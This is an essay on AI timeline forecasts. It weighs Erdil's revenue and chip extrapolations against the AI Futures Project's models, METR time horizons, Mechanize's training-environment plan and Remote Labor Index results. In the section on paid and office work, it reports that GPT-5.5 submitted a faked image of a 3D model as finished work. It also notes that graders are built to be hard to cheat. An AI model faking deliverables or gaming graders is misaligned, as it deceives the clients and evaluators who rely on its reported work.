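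Those forecasts are about when developers could build one system as capable as a person, while Erdil estimates when there will be enough chips to replace people everywhere. By his estimate of the brain's computing power, a single H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip introduced in 2022, already does about as much computing as one person. So even if his calculation is right about when AI can replace the whole remote workforce, AI might be able to do any particular remote job much earlier.

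One objection to treating a chip and a brain as equals is that a company can train a model once and run millions of copies, and can use its limited chips to replace the most productive workers first. Erdil agreed that these advantages would matter in the long run. But he replied that AI companies already had them in 2025 and were earning only about $10,000 a year for each H100 or its equivalent in other chips, roughly the world's economic output per person. He added that revenue per chip had not risen since the launch of ChatGPT, even though AI had become much more capable. The industry had earned more only by running more chips. He expected this to continue until AI had automated the whole economy, and would not have been surprised to see revenue per chip fall by 2030.

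### What had happened by late 2026

NVIDIA's growth has not slowed. Its revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026 was $115.8 billion, up 103% from $57.0 billion a year earlier. That is about $463 billion annualised, compared with about $308 billion on the straight line Erdil described. On his preferred curve, growth over that year should have fallen to about 60%, if the first doubling after 2024 took a year.

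Going from $463 billion to $20 trillion would take NVIDIA another 5.4 doublings. At one doubling a year, it would get there in early 2032, close to the date Erdil's essay gave for exponential growth. If the 30% slowdown began now, reaching $20 trillion would take 14 years, until late 2040. That is near Erdil's current median for full automation, though he may well have arrived at it another way.

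NVIDIA's own forecast is an early sign of slowing growth. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter. That would be a rise of 12%, compared with 20% the quarter before, and four quarters of 12% growth would come to about 60% a year. This is a single forecast, though, and the actual result may differ.

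The companies that sell AI have grown faster still. *An update on AI's most important number*, by Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) for Epoch, puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and would grow 7.5-fold over a full year at the 2026 pace. If the industry had followed Erdil's curve, its growth rate would have fallen each year.

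These figures are less reliable than NVIDIA's. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a public dataset, draws on company announcements and press reports and warns readers not to rely completely on any single figure. Also, when a customer buys AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price, while OpenAI counts only its own share. But accounting differences like this could not produce a 50-fold rise in less than three years.

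Even forecasters who expected fast progress were surprised. Benjamin Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that *AI 2027* predicted the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

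In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 40 years away. He shortened it to 30 years in a follow-up comment, citing revenue in particular. In March 2025, he told Barnett in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* that the leading AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he had expected in 2023.

The evidence so far counts against an early slowdown, but a later one could still come. You and Bye suggest that the jump in 2026 may be a one-off, caused by coding agents becoming good enough for everyday use late in 2025. ChatGPT had a similar effect on OpenAI's revenue, which grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold the next year. Combined revenue also nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 but took about four months to double again. Erdil predicted that revenue would not keep doubling every year for eight years, and less than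 two of those years have passed.

His claim about revenue per chip has held up better. You and Bye quote an estimate that the whole generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026. Earning that much at $10,000 per chip a year would take 17.5 million H100 equivalents, more than four times Erdil's figure of roughly four million for the end of 2024.

NVIDIA's sales suggest such a number is plausible. Erdil's figures for 2024 imply a price of about $25,000 per H100 equivalent. NVIDIA took in about $300 billion in the year to July 2026, using estimates for the quarters between its published results. If nine tenths of this came from data centres, it would be enough for about 11 million more H100 equivalents at the 2024 price. That makes 15 million in total, each earning about $12,000. The estimate leaves out purchases in early 2025, other manufacturers' chips and falling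 prices, all of which would lower revenue per chip. It also assumes that customers bought all the chips of 2024 in that year, which makes the price too low and the number of chips too high. The result could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but it does not suggest that revenue per chip has soared.

By the same rough count, the stock of chips is growing about 2.3-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold on a steady path to 10²⁶ FLOP per second. The chips are therefore ahead of that path, but this doesn't contradict the brain calculation, since spending can grow quickly now and more slowly later.

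The two leading companies may be an exception. Their revenue grew 3.5-fold in under eight months, so each chip serving customers must have earned more, unless the companies increased the number of those chips just as quickly, perhaps by moving some from training.

Steady revenue per chip is also weaker evidence about productivity than Erdil suggested. When several companies sell similar AI, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the chips. A better model then gives customers more for their money but may hardly change the seller's revenue per chip. The $10,000 is what companies can charge for a year of a chip's work, which may be far less than the work is worth.

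### Does revenue measure ability?

Erdil's forecast was about what AI could do, but revenue depends on what customers use it for. An AI able to do every remote job might therefore exist for years before it earned $20 trillion. You and Bye expect that even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, its revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while as more people started using it, which would mean that revenue already lags behind ability.

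Erdil defends using revenue on the grounds that no other measure tracks progress towards automating whole jobs nearly as well. That is a good reason to keep watching revenue, but because his first calculation is based on it, the result is a forecast of when AI will have automated remote work, not of when it first could.

Using NVIDIA's revenue has a further problem. It measures the resources going into AI rather than what AI produces, as one reader objected when a user called Sharmake reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The two can differ widely. NVIDIA's data-centre sales were running at about $430 billion a year in autumn 2026, more than twice what the generative AI industry had been earning that summer. Some of the chips do other work, such as choosing advertisements, but much of the spending is a bet on future income. In Erdil's favour, buyers can't keep making that bet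 for decades if the income never arrives, so chip sales and AI earnings should not diverge indefinitely.

The AI 2027 authors mainly object that a takeoff in AI research would break the trend. If automated researchers made AI vastly better within a year, neither NVIDIA's past revenue nor the number of chips in the world would be much of a guide. Erdil accepted that this was possible, but he saw only about a 10% chance that, within the following decade, software progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months with little growth in chips. He thought automated researchers would run short of chips and real-world data. He also expected feedback from broad automation, but only after AI had taken over much of the economy's work, which he thought was too late to bring full automation much closer.

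This reply is stronger against a takeoff in a single data centre than against a gradual acceleration. Once AI has automated a sixth of remote work, it might already make chip factories and power plants noticeably cheaper to build. Erdil did not say how much automation is needed before growth speeds up, and on his curve that threshold determines whether the last few doublings take two decades or a few years.

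### How the AI Futures Project gets earlier dates from revenue

The AI Futures Project has also extrapolated from revenue. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* started from the leading AI companies' 2025 revenue, which was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters gave this some weight but did not rely on it, partly because every earlier fast-growing technology industry had levelled off and partly because they did not know what revenue would correspond to human-level AI.

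In August 2026 they made revenue one of three ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes three steps:

1. They fit a curve relating the leading AI developer's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points.
2. They guess how much that company will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder.
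3. They use their main model of AI progress to work out when the index will reach the matching score.

The index was rising by about 15 points a year, which implies tenfold annual revenue growth. The forecasters expected this to slow soon, and used five- to sevenfold growth as their median for the current rate. Revenue depends on AI progress and not directly on the date, as does the time-horizon trend in the December 2025 model.

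The difference from Erdil's result comes from the starting figures, the target and the slowdown. The table below separates their effects, using sixfold growth for the leading developer and, purely for illustration, the assumption that an Automated Coder arrives when that company earns $1 trillion a year.

| Starting point in 2026 and target | With no slowdown | With growth falling 30% per doubling |
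|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, from $463 billion to $20 trillion, doubling every year | 5.4 years | 14 years |
| Leading developer, from $65 billion to $20 trillion | 3.2 years | 17 years |
| Leading developer, from $65 billion to $1 trillion | 1.5 years | 2.8 years |

Extrapolating from the leading developer instead of NVIDIA shortens the estimate by only about two years if growth stays constant. If growth slows with each doubling, the switch doesn't shorten it at all, because the developer starts from a lower figure and needs more doublings. Lowering the target matters more, because Erdil's slowdown adds little more than a year to the time needed to reach $1 trillion but more than a decade to the time needed to reach $20 trillion.

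The project's August forecasts combined three methods, based on revenue, time horizons and estimates of how much AI speeds up human coders, and then allowed for factors outside the model. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. They trusted the speed-up method most, because they had a clearer idea of the speed-up an Automated Coder would bring than of the revenue. They acknowledged they might have unconsciously chosen settings that confirmed their existing views.

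Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog raised some problems that also affect Erdil's method. A company can earn more by winning customers or arranging favourable financing without making its AI any more capable. It can also build a much better model and earn little from it if competitors' models are nearly as good. The forecasters note that their curve leaves out profit margins and how many chips a company sets aside for customers, and that revenue depends on both.

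Erdil has to extrapolate revenue until remote work is automated. The AI Futures Project extrapolates it only until coding is automated, and relies on its model of AI research for the rest. If research did not speed up much after that, the project would need another explanation of how AI comes to automate the remaining jobs. In that case, a long slowdown in revenue or chip production would push back its forecast as well as Erdil's.

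## Will scaling and reinforcement learning produce AI that can do a whole remote job?

Revenue and chip counts may indicate when AI will take over remote work, but they don't show which abilities a model still needs to do a whole job. In 2025 the Epoch alumni made a separate argument based on the abilities AI still lacked, while the AI 2027 authors relied on the trend in time horizons.

### Why ordinary skills could be the hard ones

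Besiroglu gave Patel an evolutionary explanation for Moravec's paradox. People have had advanced language for perhaps 100,000 years and chess for far less, he said, so evolution has had little time to make brains good at either. Evolution has worked on perception, movement and the pursuit of goals since long before there were humans. This would make it easier for a machine to match people at chess than at getting by in an unfamiliar setting, where human skills are much more refined.

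Erdil proposed judging which skills evolution has refined by how much people differ in them. In a conversation with Barnett, he estimated that taking chess programs from club player to world champion level required about five orders of magnitude of computing and software progress. Human brains differ little in size or energy use, so such a wide gap suggests that evolution never optimised them for chess. Barnett contrasted this with assembling flat-pack furniture, which almost anyone can do. Erdil expects machines to have more trouble reaching ordinary human ability in skills that nearly everyone has, though he called this a tendency with exceptions.

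Employers mostly test for skills that vary among candidates. A programming interview might consist of short puzzles, because people who are good at puzzles tend to be good at long projects too. The interviewer assumes that the candidate can notice a mistake or change a plan. An AI model may be good at puzzles without having these other abilities. Besiroglu pointed out that the best model at programming contests in early 2025 was not the best at helping with everyday code.

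The alumni's favourite example was Anthropic's Claude playing the 1990s video game Pokémon Red. Claude had learned enough from online walkthroughs that it could probably have told a player how to get out of Mount Moon, a cave early in the game, but it wandered around the cave for two or three days. Erdil said that when language models took a wrong door in a game, they often concluded that the game was broken. When Barnett gave routine computer tasks to Operator, an OpenAI agent, it also got stuck, going in loops on web pages even though a chatbot could probably have explained how to leave them.

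Erdil also gave examples of failures that are hard to blame on poor memory, because the tasks needed almost none. In a puzzle by Colin Fraser, who writes about the limits of language models, one of ten files contains a password worth $3, and opening a file costs $1. Finding the password takes five or six tries on average, so the best choice is to open none. The models usually opened files anyway and lost money. Barnett expected AI to overcome this kind of failure within a few years, while Erdil thought it would take longer.

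Patel raised a good objection to the evolutionary argument. He said that long-term planning seems to separate people from other animals, so it should be a recent skill and therefore easy for AI. Erdil replied that animals also pursue long-term goals, and that people's main advantage is language and culture, which let them learn from one another. But "agency" covers both stalking a gazelle and running a six-month project, and the paradox leads to different predictions for the two. It therefore supports expecting uneven progress more than it supports any particular date.

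### How many abilities are missing?

Besiroglu tried to estimate how far AI still had to go. In about ten years it had gained roughly three major abilities: playing complex games, using language, and abstract reasoning, including maths and coding. Training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude in that time, or about three orders of magnitude for each ability. He thought compute might grow by another three or four before data centres, chip factories and power plants took up a sizeable share of the world's output.

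That is enough for one more ability, but he suggested that three might be missing: staying coherent over very long tasks, acting autonomously, and understanding images, sound and text together as a person does. If each takes three orders of magnitude more compute, as earlier abilities did, AI needs nine more in total, and five or six of them have to come after the rapid growth ends. On the steady path in Erdil's chip calculation, where each factor of ten takes about four and a half years, those five or six would take another 22 to 27 years. Counting from 2030, the last ability would arrive in the 2050s. This is later than the 2045 date Erdil gave Patel, so he presumably expected some abilities to need less compute or growth to speed up.

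The count is only as reliable as the list of abilities, and Barnett used nearly the same list to support an earlier date. He said full automation might be only 10 to 15 years away if three or four abilities were left and AI kept gaining them at the past rate. Erdil answered that compute could not keep growing so fast. He also distrusted any claim that only a few abilities remained, because solving one problem tends to expose others. Models had become much better at common-sense questions, such as what happens to an object when someone moves the thing beneath it, without transforming the economy.

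He did expect another ability as important as mathematical reasoning to emerge by 2030, but he guessed it would be something other than agency. He gave AI about a 15% chance of matching the human brain by then.

Patel argued that the next abilities, such as agency, might need little extra compute. By his account, turning a language model into a useful chatbot had taken about 1% more compute, and teaching models to reason had also taken a small fraction of the total. Besiroglu replied that reasoning seemed easy to add in 2025 because developers had already built what it depended on. In 2015 they would have had to learn to train on tens of thousands of chips, collect trillions of words of text and make the models fast enough for reinforcement learning. Patel said that this was his point, since the groundwork now existed. Erdil recalled that AlphaZero, which taught itself Go and chess, had once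 looked like such groundwork too, but attempts to apply its method to maths had gone badly.

Neither comparison shows whether scaling and reinforcement learning will be enough. AlphaZero knew nothing outside its games, whereas language models already have broad knowledge that further training can draw on. It is harder to say how far skills learned on some tasks transfer to others, and Barnett called this a large part of his disagreement with Erdil. Barnett would not have expected training on text to produce models that could hold a complex conversation, so he was more willing to expect further surprises of that kind.

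The alumni also thought that other forecasters underestimated how much jobs involve. Erdil expected AI to be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, but thought this would mean little because even travel agents spend most of their time on other things. Patel said that the rest of computer work was made up of similar tasks. Erdil replied that everything people do is made up of body movements, and that the hard part is combining them.

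Arithmetic partly supports him. If an agent can't recover from any error, getting each of ten steps right 90% of the time means completing all ten only 35% of the time. It would need about 99% reliability at each step to finish nine times out of ten. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can finish with much lower reliability at each step, which is why the failures in Mount Moon seemed so important.

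### What METR's time horizons measure

The scenario authors could answer these examples with a measured trend, the growth of METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, call the horizons the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding, though they acknowledge flaws. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that horizons were doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5. Both had previously estimated 5.5.

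METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experienced professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If h is four hours and β is 1, the AI succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

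A four-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, and the agent usually works several times faster than a person. Its chance of success on a four-hour task can be well above or below 50%, depending on the task. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

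Erdil objected that a test of this kind has to use compact tasks with a clear measure of success. In his example, someone has scrambled a model's internal settings, and the AI has to restore most of the model's original performance. A person who could do that would probably be a good researcher, but an AI might do it and still lack much of what even an ordinary employee can do, such as making sense of vague instructions in a very large codebase.

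METR largely agrees, warning that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, because most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when it was checked automatically. METR also likens the times people took on its tasks to those of a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the project would often be faster, so an AI with a two-hour horizon might not match two hours of that employee's work.

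This makes it hard to apply a horizon directly to remote work, but it doesn't necessarily imply a long delay. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels, and expects horizons across all valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some office job is a hundredth of its horizon in software, reaching software's current level would take between six and seven doublings. That is a little over two years if the horizon doubles every four months, and less than four years if it doubles every seven. AI 2027's case is strong if messy work follows the same kind of trend from a lower starting point, while Erdil's is strong if it doesn't. In 2025, he saw no clear trend in agency to extrapolate.

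The measurements are also uncertain. METR (2026) lists about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and reports that reasonable changes to the curve could cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% or double their 80% horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that systematic errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error of a factor of two in the horizon shifts a forecast by one doubling time, which is only about four months. Forecasts could be further off if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, because the doubling time itself could then be wrong. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

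Some tenfold increases in time horizon are also much easier than others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *AI 2027* extrapolated from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which falls within this range, so some of the growth around that time probably reflected little new ability.

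In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that the longest 50% time horizon in January 2026 was about 5 hours, and that her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could complete nearly all of METR's tasks. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. Jurkovic guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 250 hours, far longer than those tasks could measure.

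In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) addressed part of this by using much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support both Erdil's criticism of the tidy tasks and the prediction that progress on them would continue.

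### Mechanize's plan to train agency

The founders of Mechanize thought developers could teach models the missing abilities with better training data. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, observe that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the narrow tasks they practise and much less good at anything else. They blame the data rather than the learning method. In their view, the internet supplied enough text to teach models language, but not enough to make them reliable agents. They compare this shortage to training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980, which would have been far too little regardless of the number of chips.

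In March 2025, Erdil thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of records of models making and carrying out plans would be enough to fix the problem. No such records existed, and he did not know what it would cost to produce them.

Mechanize's method starts with recordings of professionals at work. A model learns from these until it succeeds at least occasionally, since a model that always fails gets no useful reward. It then practises in a simulated workplace. The simulations of 2025 were crude. Some had an office chat without search, and most didn't allow several AI agents to work together. Grading the work was even harder, because a program can check whether code passes its tests but can't easily check whether the code will be hard to maintain in two years or whether the customer wanted something else.

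In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimate how much practice this might take. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 maths problems. A person who took five minutes on each would need about six years of non-stop work. Companies would have to raise the compute for reinforcement learning about a thousandfold to match what they use for the earlier training on text. If the number of tasks grew in proportion, the model would need roughly 6,000 years' worth of human work. They round this to 10,000 and expect practice on that scale to make models adaptable, as training on more text did for GPT-3 in 2020.

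They proposed to get much of it from "replication training", in which the AI receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to build one that behaves identically. The AI's program is easy to grade against the original, though people still have to write thorough tests. Long replication tasks give the AI practice in noticing and recovering from its own errors. But they doubted this would be the last step to full automation, because a model trained this way might still be a poor manager or planner outside software.

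Work without an answer key needs more expensive preparation. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), in *Sweatshop data is over*, argue that full-time experts have to build these tasks, because no simple script can judge whether an AI would make an effective lawyer. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, calculate what an AI company should be willing to pay. They expected an attempt at a task to run to about 500,000 tokens before long. At $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts,

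500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 × 64 = $480.

If the company uses the task in five training runs, it spends $2,400 on compute, so it makes little sense to save money by buying a poor task for $100. They predicted that companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

The prediction looks reasonable. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that one Mechanize engineer took about a week to build a task and spent most of that time making the grader fair and hard to cheat. A week of a skilled engineer's time costs thousands of dollars.

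The volume they wanted would be hard to afford at that price. Ten thousand years of non-stop work is about 88 million hours. If a typical task takes a person ten hours, that is nearly nine million tasks, which would cost $21 billion at $2,400 each. If a typical task takes a working month, half a million tasks would be enough and would cost about $1.2 billion at the same price, though longer tasks would surely cost more to build. The plan therefore seems to require AI to help make its own training tasks. Mechanize was already doing this. Its engineers spend most of their time prompting coding agents and expect to automate more of the process.

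Better environments may also fail to speed up progress beyond the existing trend. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes the idea that good environments would cause a sudden jump. It argues that improved environments probably produced a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so a forecast that extends the trend already assumes more such improvements.

How much a model can learn this way is also uncertain. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that ordinary training on text gives a model something to learn from at every token. With a pass-or-fail task, the model may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets any feedback. On Mechanize's figures, it would get a single yes or no for 500,000 tokens. This supports the case for making each task informative, but it also suggests that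 practising month-long projects will be very expensive.

### Why a slow forecast didn't rule out the business

Mechanize's founders started a company to bring about full automation, though they expected it to take decades. If AI is held back by a lack of realistic practice, a company that can supply that practice has something valuable to sell, even if full automation takes 20 years. Mechanize estimated the world's wages at about $60 trillion a year, so AI that did a thousandth of that work at the same price would earn $60 billion a year.

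The company also had customers from the start. In Epoch's newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Coding was a convenient place to start because graders work best there. The founders thought software engineering might be among both the first and the last white-collar jobs to be automated, since AI would soon write most code but would take much longer to replace the engineer who decides what to build.

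The founders could not consistently believe both that Mechanize would quickly solve agency and that their forecasts were right. Erdil's two-decade forecast makes more sense if he expected many companies to build such environments, slowly and at great expense. He also allowed for the work going unexpectedly well, giving a 30% chance of full automation within ten years.

### Results on paid and office work

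The Remote Labor Index is a closer test of remote work than METR's tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI introduced it in October 2025. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), it contains 240 real projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. People then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

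| Date | Agent | Projects acceptable to a client |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports the last figure, along with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best result has risen from about 6 to about 99 out of 240 projects in 13 months.

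Part of the improvement came from how the July tests were run. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The budget for each project was up to $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, because Fable 5's tokens cost more. Fable 5 attempted only 218 projects before American export controls interrupted the test, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest. An employer can also use a critic and a larger budget, so these gains are real, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly the underlying models are improving.

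In the July results, the time a person needed for a project did not predict how hard it was for AI, although it does in programming. Erdil was right to doubt that time horizons measured on software would carry over to other remote work. An AI could have a time horizon of several days in coding and still fail an animation job that takes a person three hours.

AI agents still had serious trouble using ordinary software that summer. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with AI, the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold. To judge a project fairly, an agent has to open the files in the right professional program and inspect them, which the Center considered current agents' weakest skill. GPT-5.5 had submitted a faked image of a 3D model, for example, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the model itself. The AI judges' errors are good evidence for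 Mechanize's prediction that grading would be a bottleneck. But scores more than doubled in the next four months, so the difficulty of grading did not hold progress back for long.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the institute's own work, including graphic design and planning research. When Epoch's Anson Ho had earlier tried to automate his job, AI failed every task. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average, which can still leave someone else to find and fix the rest. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newest leaders, and found that none reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

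The alumni's claim that a job requires more than success at separate tasks has therefore held up so far, but their expectations about speed have been less accurate. In March 2025 Erdil said agency was improving nowhere near as fast as maths, and that a rapid trend on an agency benchmark he trusted would change his mind. The Remote Labor Index is a reasonable candidate for such a benchmark, since an agent has to take a whole project to a finished product. If agency means completing a project that a client has clearly described, his guess that something else would come first now looks doubtful.

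Besiroglu's count also looks too pessimistic for this kind of ability. Even at the past rate of about one order of magnitude a year, training compute would have grown roughly tenfold in those 13 months, not a thousandfold. He could reply that the models were using an ability they had already gained, or that they are still only partly agentic. His count has no threshold for how good AI must be before an ability counts as unlocked, so it is hard to refute.

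### An unfamiliar game

Erdil and Besiroglu suggested a test that would avoid some of these ambiguities. The AI would have to finish a game from the online store Steam released after its training data ends, so that it can't have read any guides to the game. Most such games are not very difficult for people. Besiroglu said success would change his views substantially. Erdil told Barnett that competence at unfamiliar Pokémon games would change his views more than revenue growth, which had already led him to shorten his forecast.

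Finishing Pokémon Red would be weaker evidence than finishing a new game because so many walkthroughs of it exist. AI had learned to play StarCraft at a high level by 2019, but that is also a poor test because developers trained a system specifically for that game. A fair test would use several new games and give the agent only the screen and the normal controls, without software that locates exits for it, since finding them is part of the task.

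The results from METR, the Remote Labor Index and Epoch don't show whether AI can pass this test. Their tasks all come with written instructions, whereas a new game may require the agent to work out the goal, try something, and realise that it has misunderstood. The results also provide little evidence about whether AI could stay in a job for months, learning what colleagues want and changing its priorities when theirs change. Success at new games would be strong evidence that AI no longer fails as it did in Mount Moon. Failure would be harder to interpret, because an AI that is bad at games might still do well in most office jobs, where it would have colleagues to ask and plenty of written advice.

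## Will AI research be automated before the rest of remote work?

*AI 2027* predicts that AI companies will automate their own research first and other remote jobs soon afterwards. In the scenario, AI starts building robots and factories on a large scale only in 2028, once it far exceeds human ability. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs, in many industries, before it can fully replace researchers.

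If AI research is automated first, automated researchers can speed up the automation of every other job, but they can't do this if research is about as hard to automate as remote work in general. Lifland told AXRP that his median wait between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI was about 1.25 years, although his median dates for them were three years apart. A small chance of a very long wait pushes the later date back without changing the median wait much.

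### Who adopts AI first

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to researchers who expect AI to spread slowly, names AI companies, the government and the military as the users that matter most in the AI 2027 scenario. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI and can use a new model as soon as they have it. The scenario authors think the most eager users will determine how quickly AI changes the world, so it matters little if hospitals and courts hold back. They accept that industry is harder because it requires building robots and refitting factories, but they expect AI to help with that.

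This is a good reason to expect AI companies to use each new ability first, but it doesn't show which abilities AI will gain first. For that, AI 2027 relies on the companies' wish to automate research and their data on how their staff do it.

### The value of research and the value of labour

Erdil and Barnett argued the opposite in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), starting with how much research and development (R&D) has contributed to growth. US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 percentage points of this to research funded by private firms. Erdil and Barnett added another 0.2 points for public research, which gets only about a quarter of the money but seems to have wider benefits. That makes 0.4 points, about a fifth of the growth. About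 half of the growth came from giving each worker more capital, such as machines and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

Raising labour in the US economy by 1% raises output by about 0.6%, which Erdil and Barnett put at roughly five times the effect of 1% more R&D. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on researchers. Erdil and Barnett concluded that most of AI's revenue would come from outside research, and that the resulting economic growth would fund investment in more machines and more AI.

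The figure of a fifth probably understates the importance of research. Companies add equipment only while doing so is profitable, and in standard growth models it stops being profitable unless technology improves, so some of the growth credited to capital depends on earlier research. Erdil and Barnett attribute half of the improvement in technology and efficiency to research. If that improvement is what keeps investment profitable, research is responsible for closer to half of growth than a fifth. The share also depends on what counts as research. Patel gave the example of AI replacing the process engineers at the chipmaker TSMC and finding ways to get more working chips from each batch. He would call that R&D, though a company might not record it that way.

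Knowing where AI's value will come from wouldn't tell us which jobs it will automate first. Erdil and Barnett argued that companies have less reason to automate research because most of its benefits go to others. But an AI company can gain a great deal by keeping a better training method secret for a few months, even if research is a small part of the economy.

Their argument about skills is more relevant to whether research will be automated first. They took 14 tasks that an occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that AI could do only six of them with abstract reasoning alone. Just one of the five most important tasks was among them. The others included handling toxic materials and examining tissue samples. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 classify the tasks in 12 research occupations, and again much of the work required physical presence or complex computer use. They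 argued that by the time AI could do all of this, it would already have automated many routine jobs.

That argument is convincing for medicine but less so for AI research, where the experiments run on computers. AI researchers do still have to manage long projects, work with colleagues and recover from mistakes, as other remote workers do. This is a reason to think AI research is about as hard to automate as other complex remote jobs, but not a reason to think it is harder.

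### Growth in everything at once

Besiroglu invoked the Industrial Revolution, which nobody calls a "horsepower explosion", because its many innovations depended on one another.

Erdil's example was the light bulb. The basic idea is simple, since a hot enough wire glows, but Thomas Edison had to try many filaments to find one that was durable and efficient. Most American homes had no electricity, so he also had to build power plants and lines. Besiroglu made a similar point about solar panels. Nobody in 2005 had a design for the panels of 2025. Manufacturers learned to make them by building earlier ones, while other industries supplied better materials.

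Patel objected that the obvious difference between today and 1750 is technology, which comes from research. Erdil answered that research was necessary, but that neither research alone nor labour and capital alone could sustain such growth. He and Besiroglu expect AI to produce explosive growth because it lets the economy expand all three at once. They compared this with China's growth of 10% or more a year, which came from adding capital and adopting new technology without a comparable increase in the number of workers. With AI, the workforce can grow as fast as the supply of chips.

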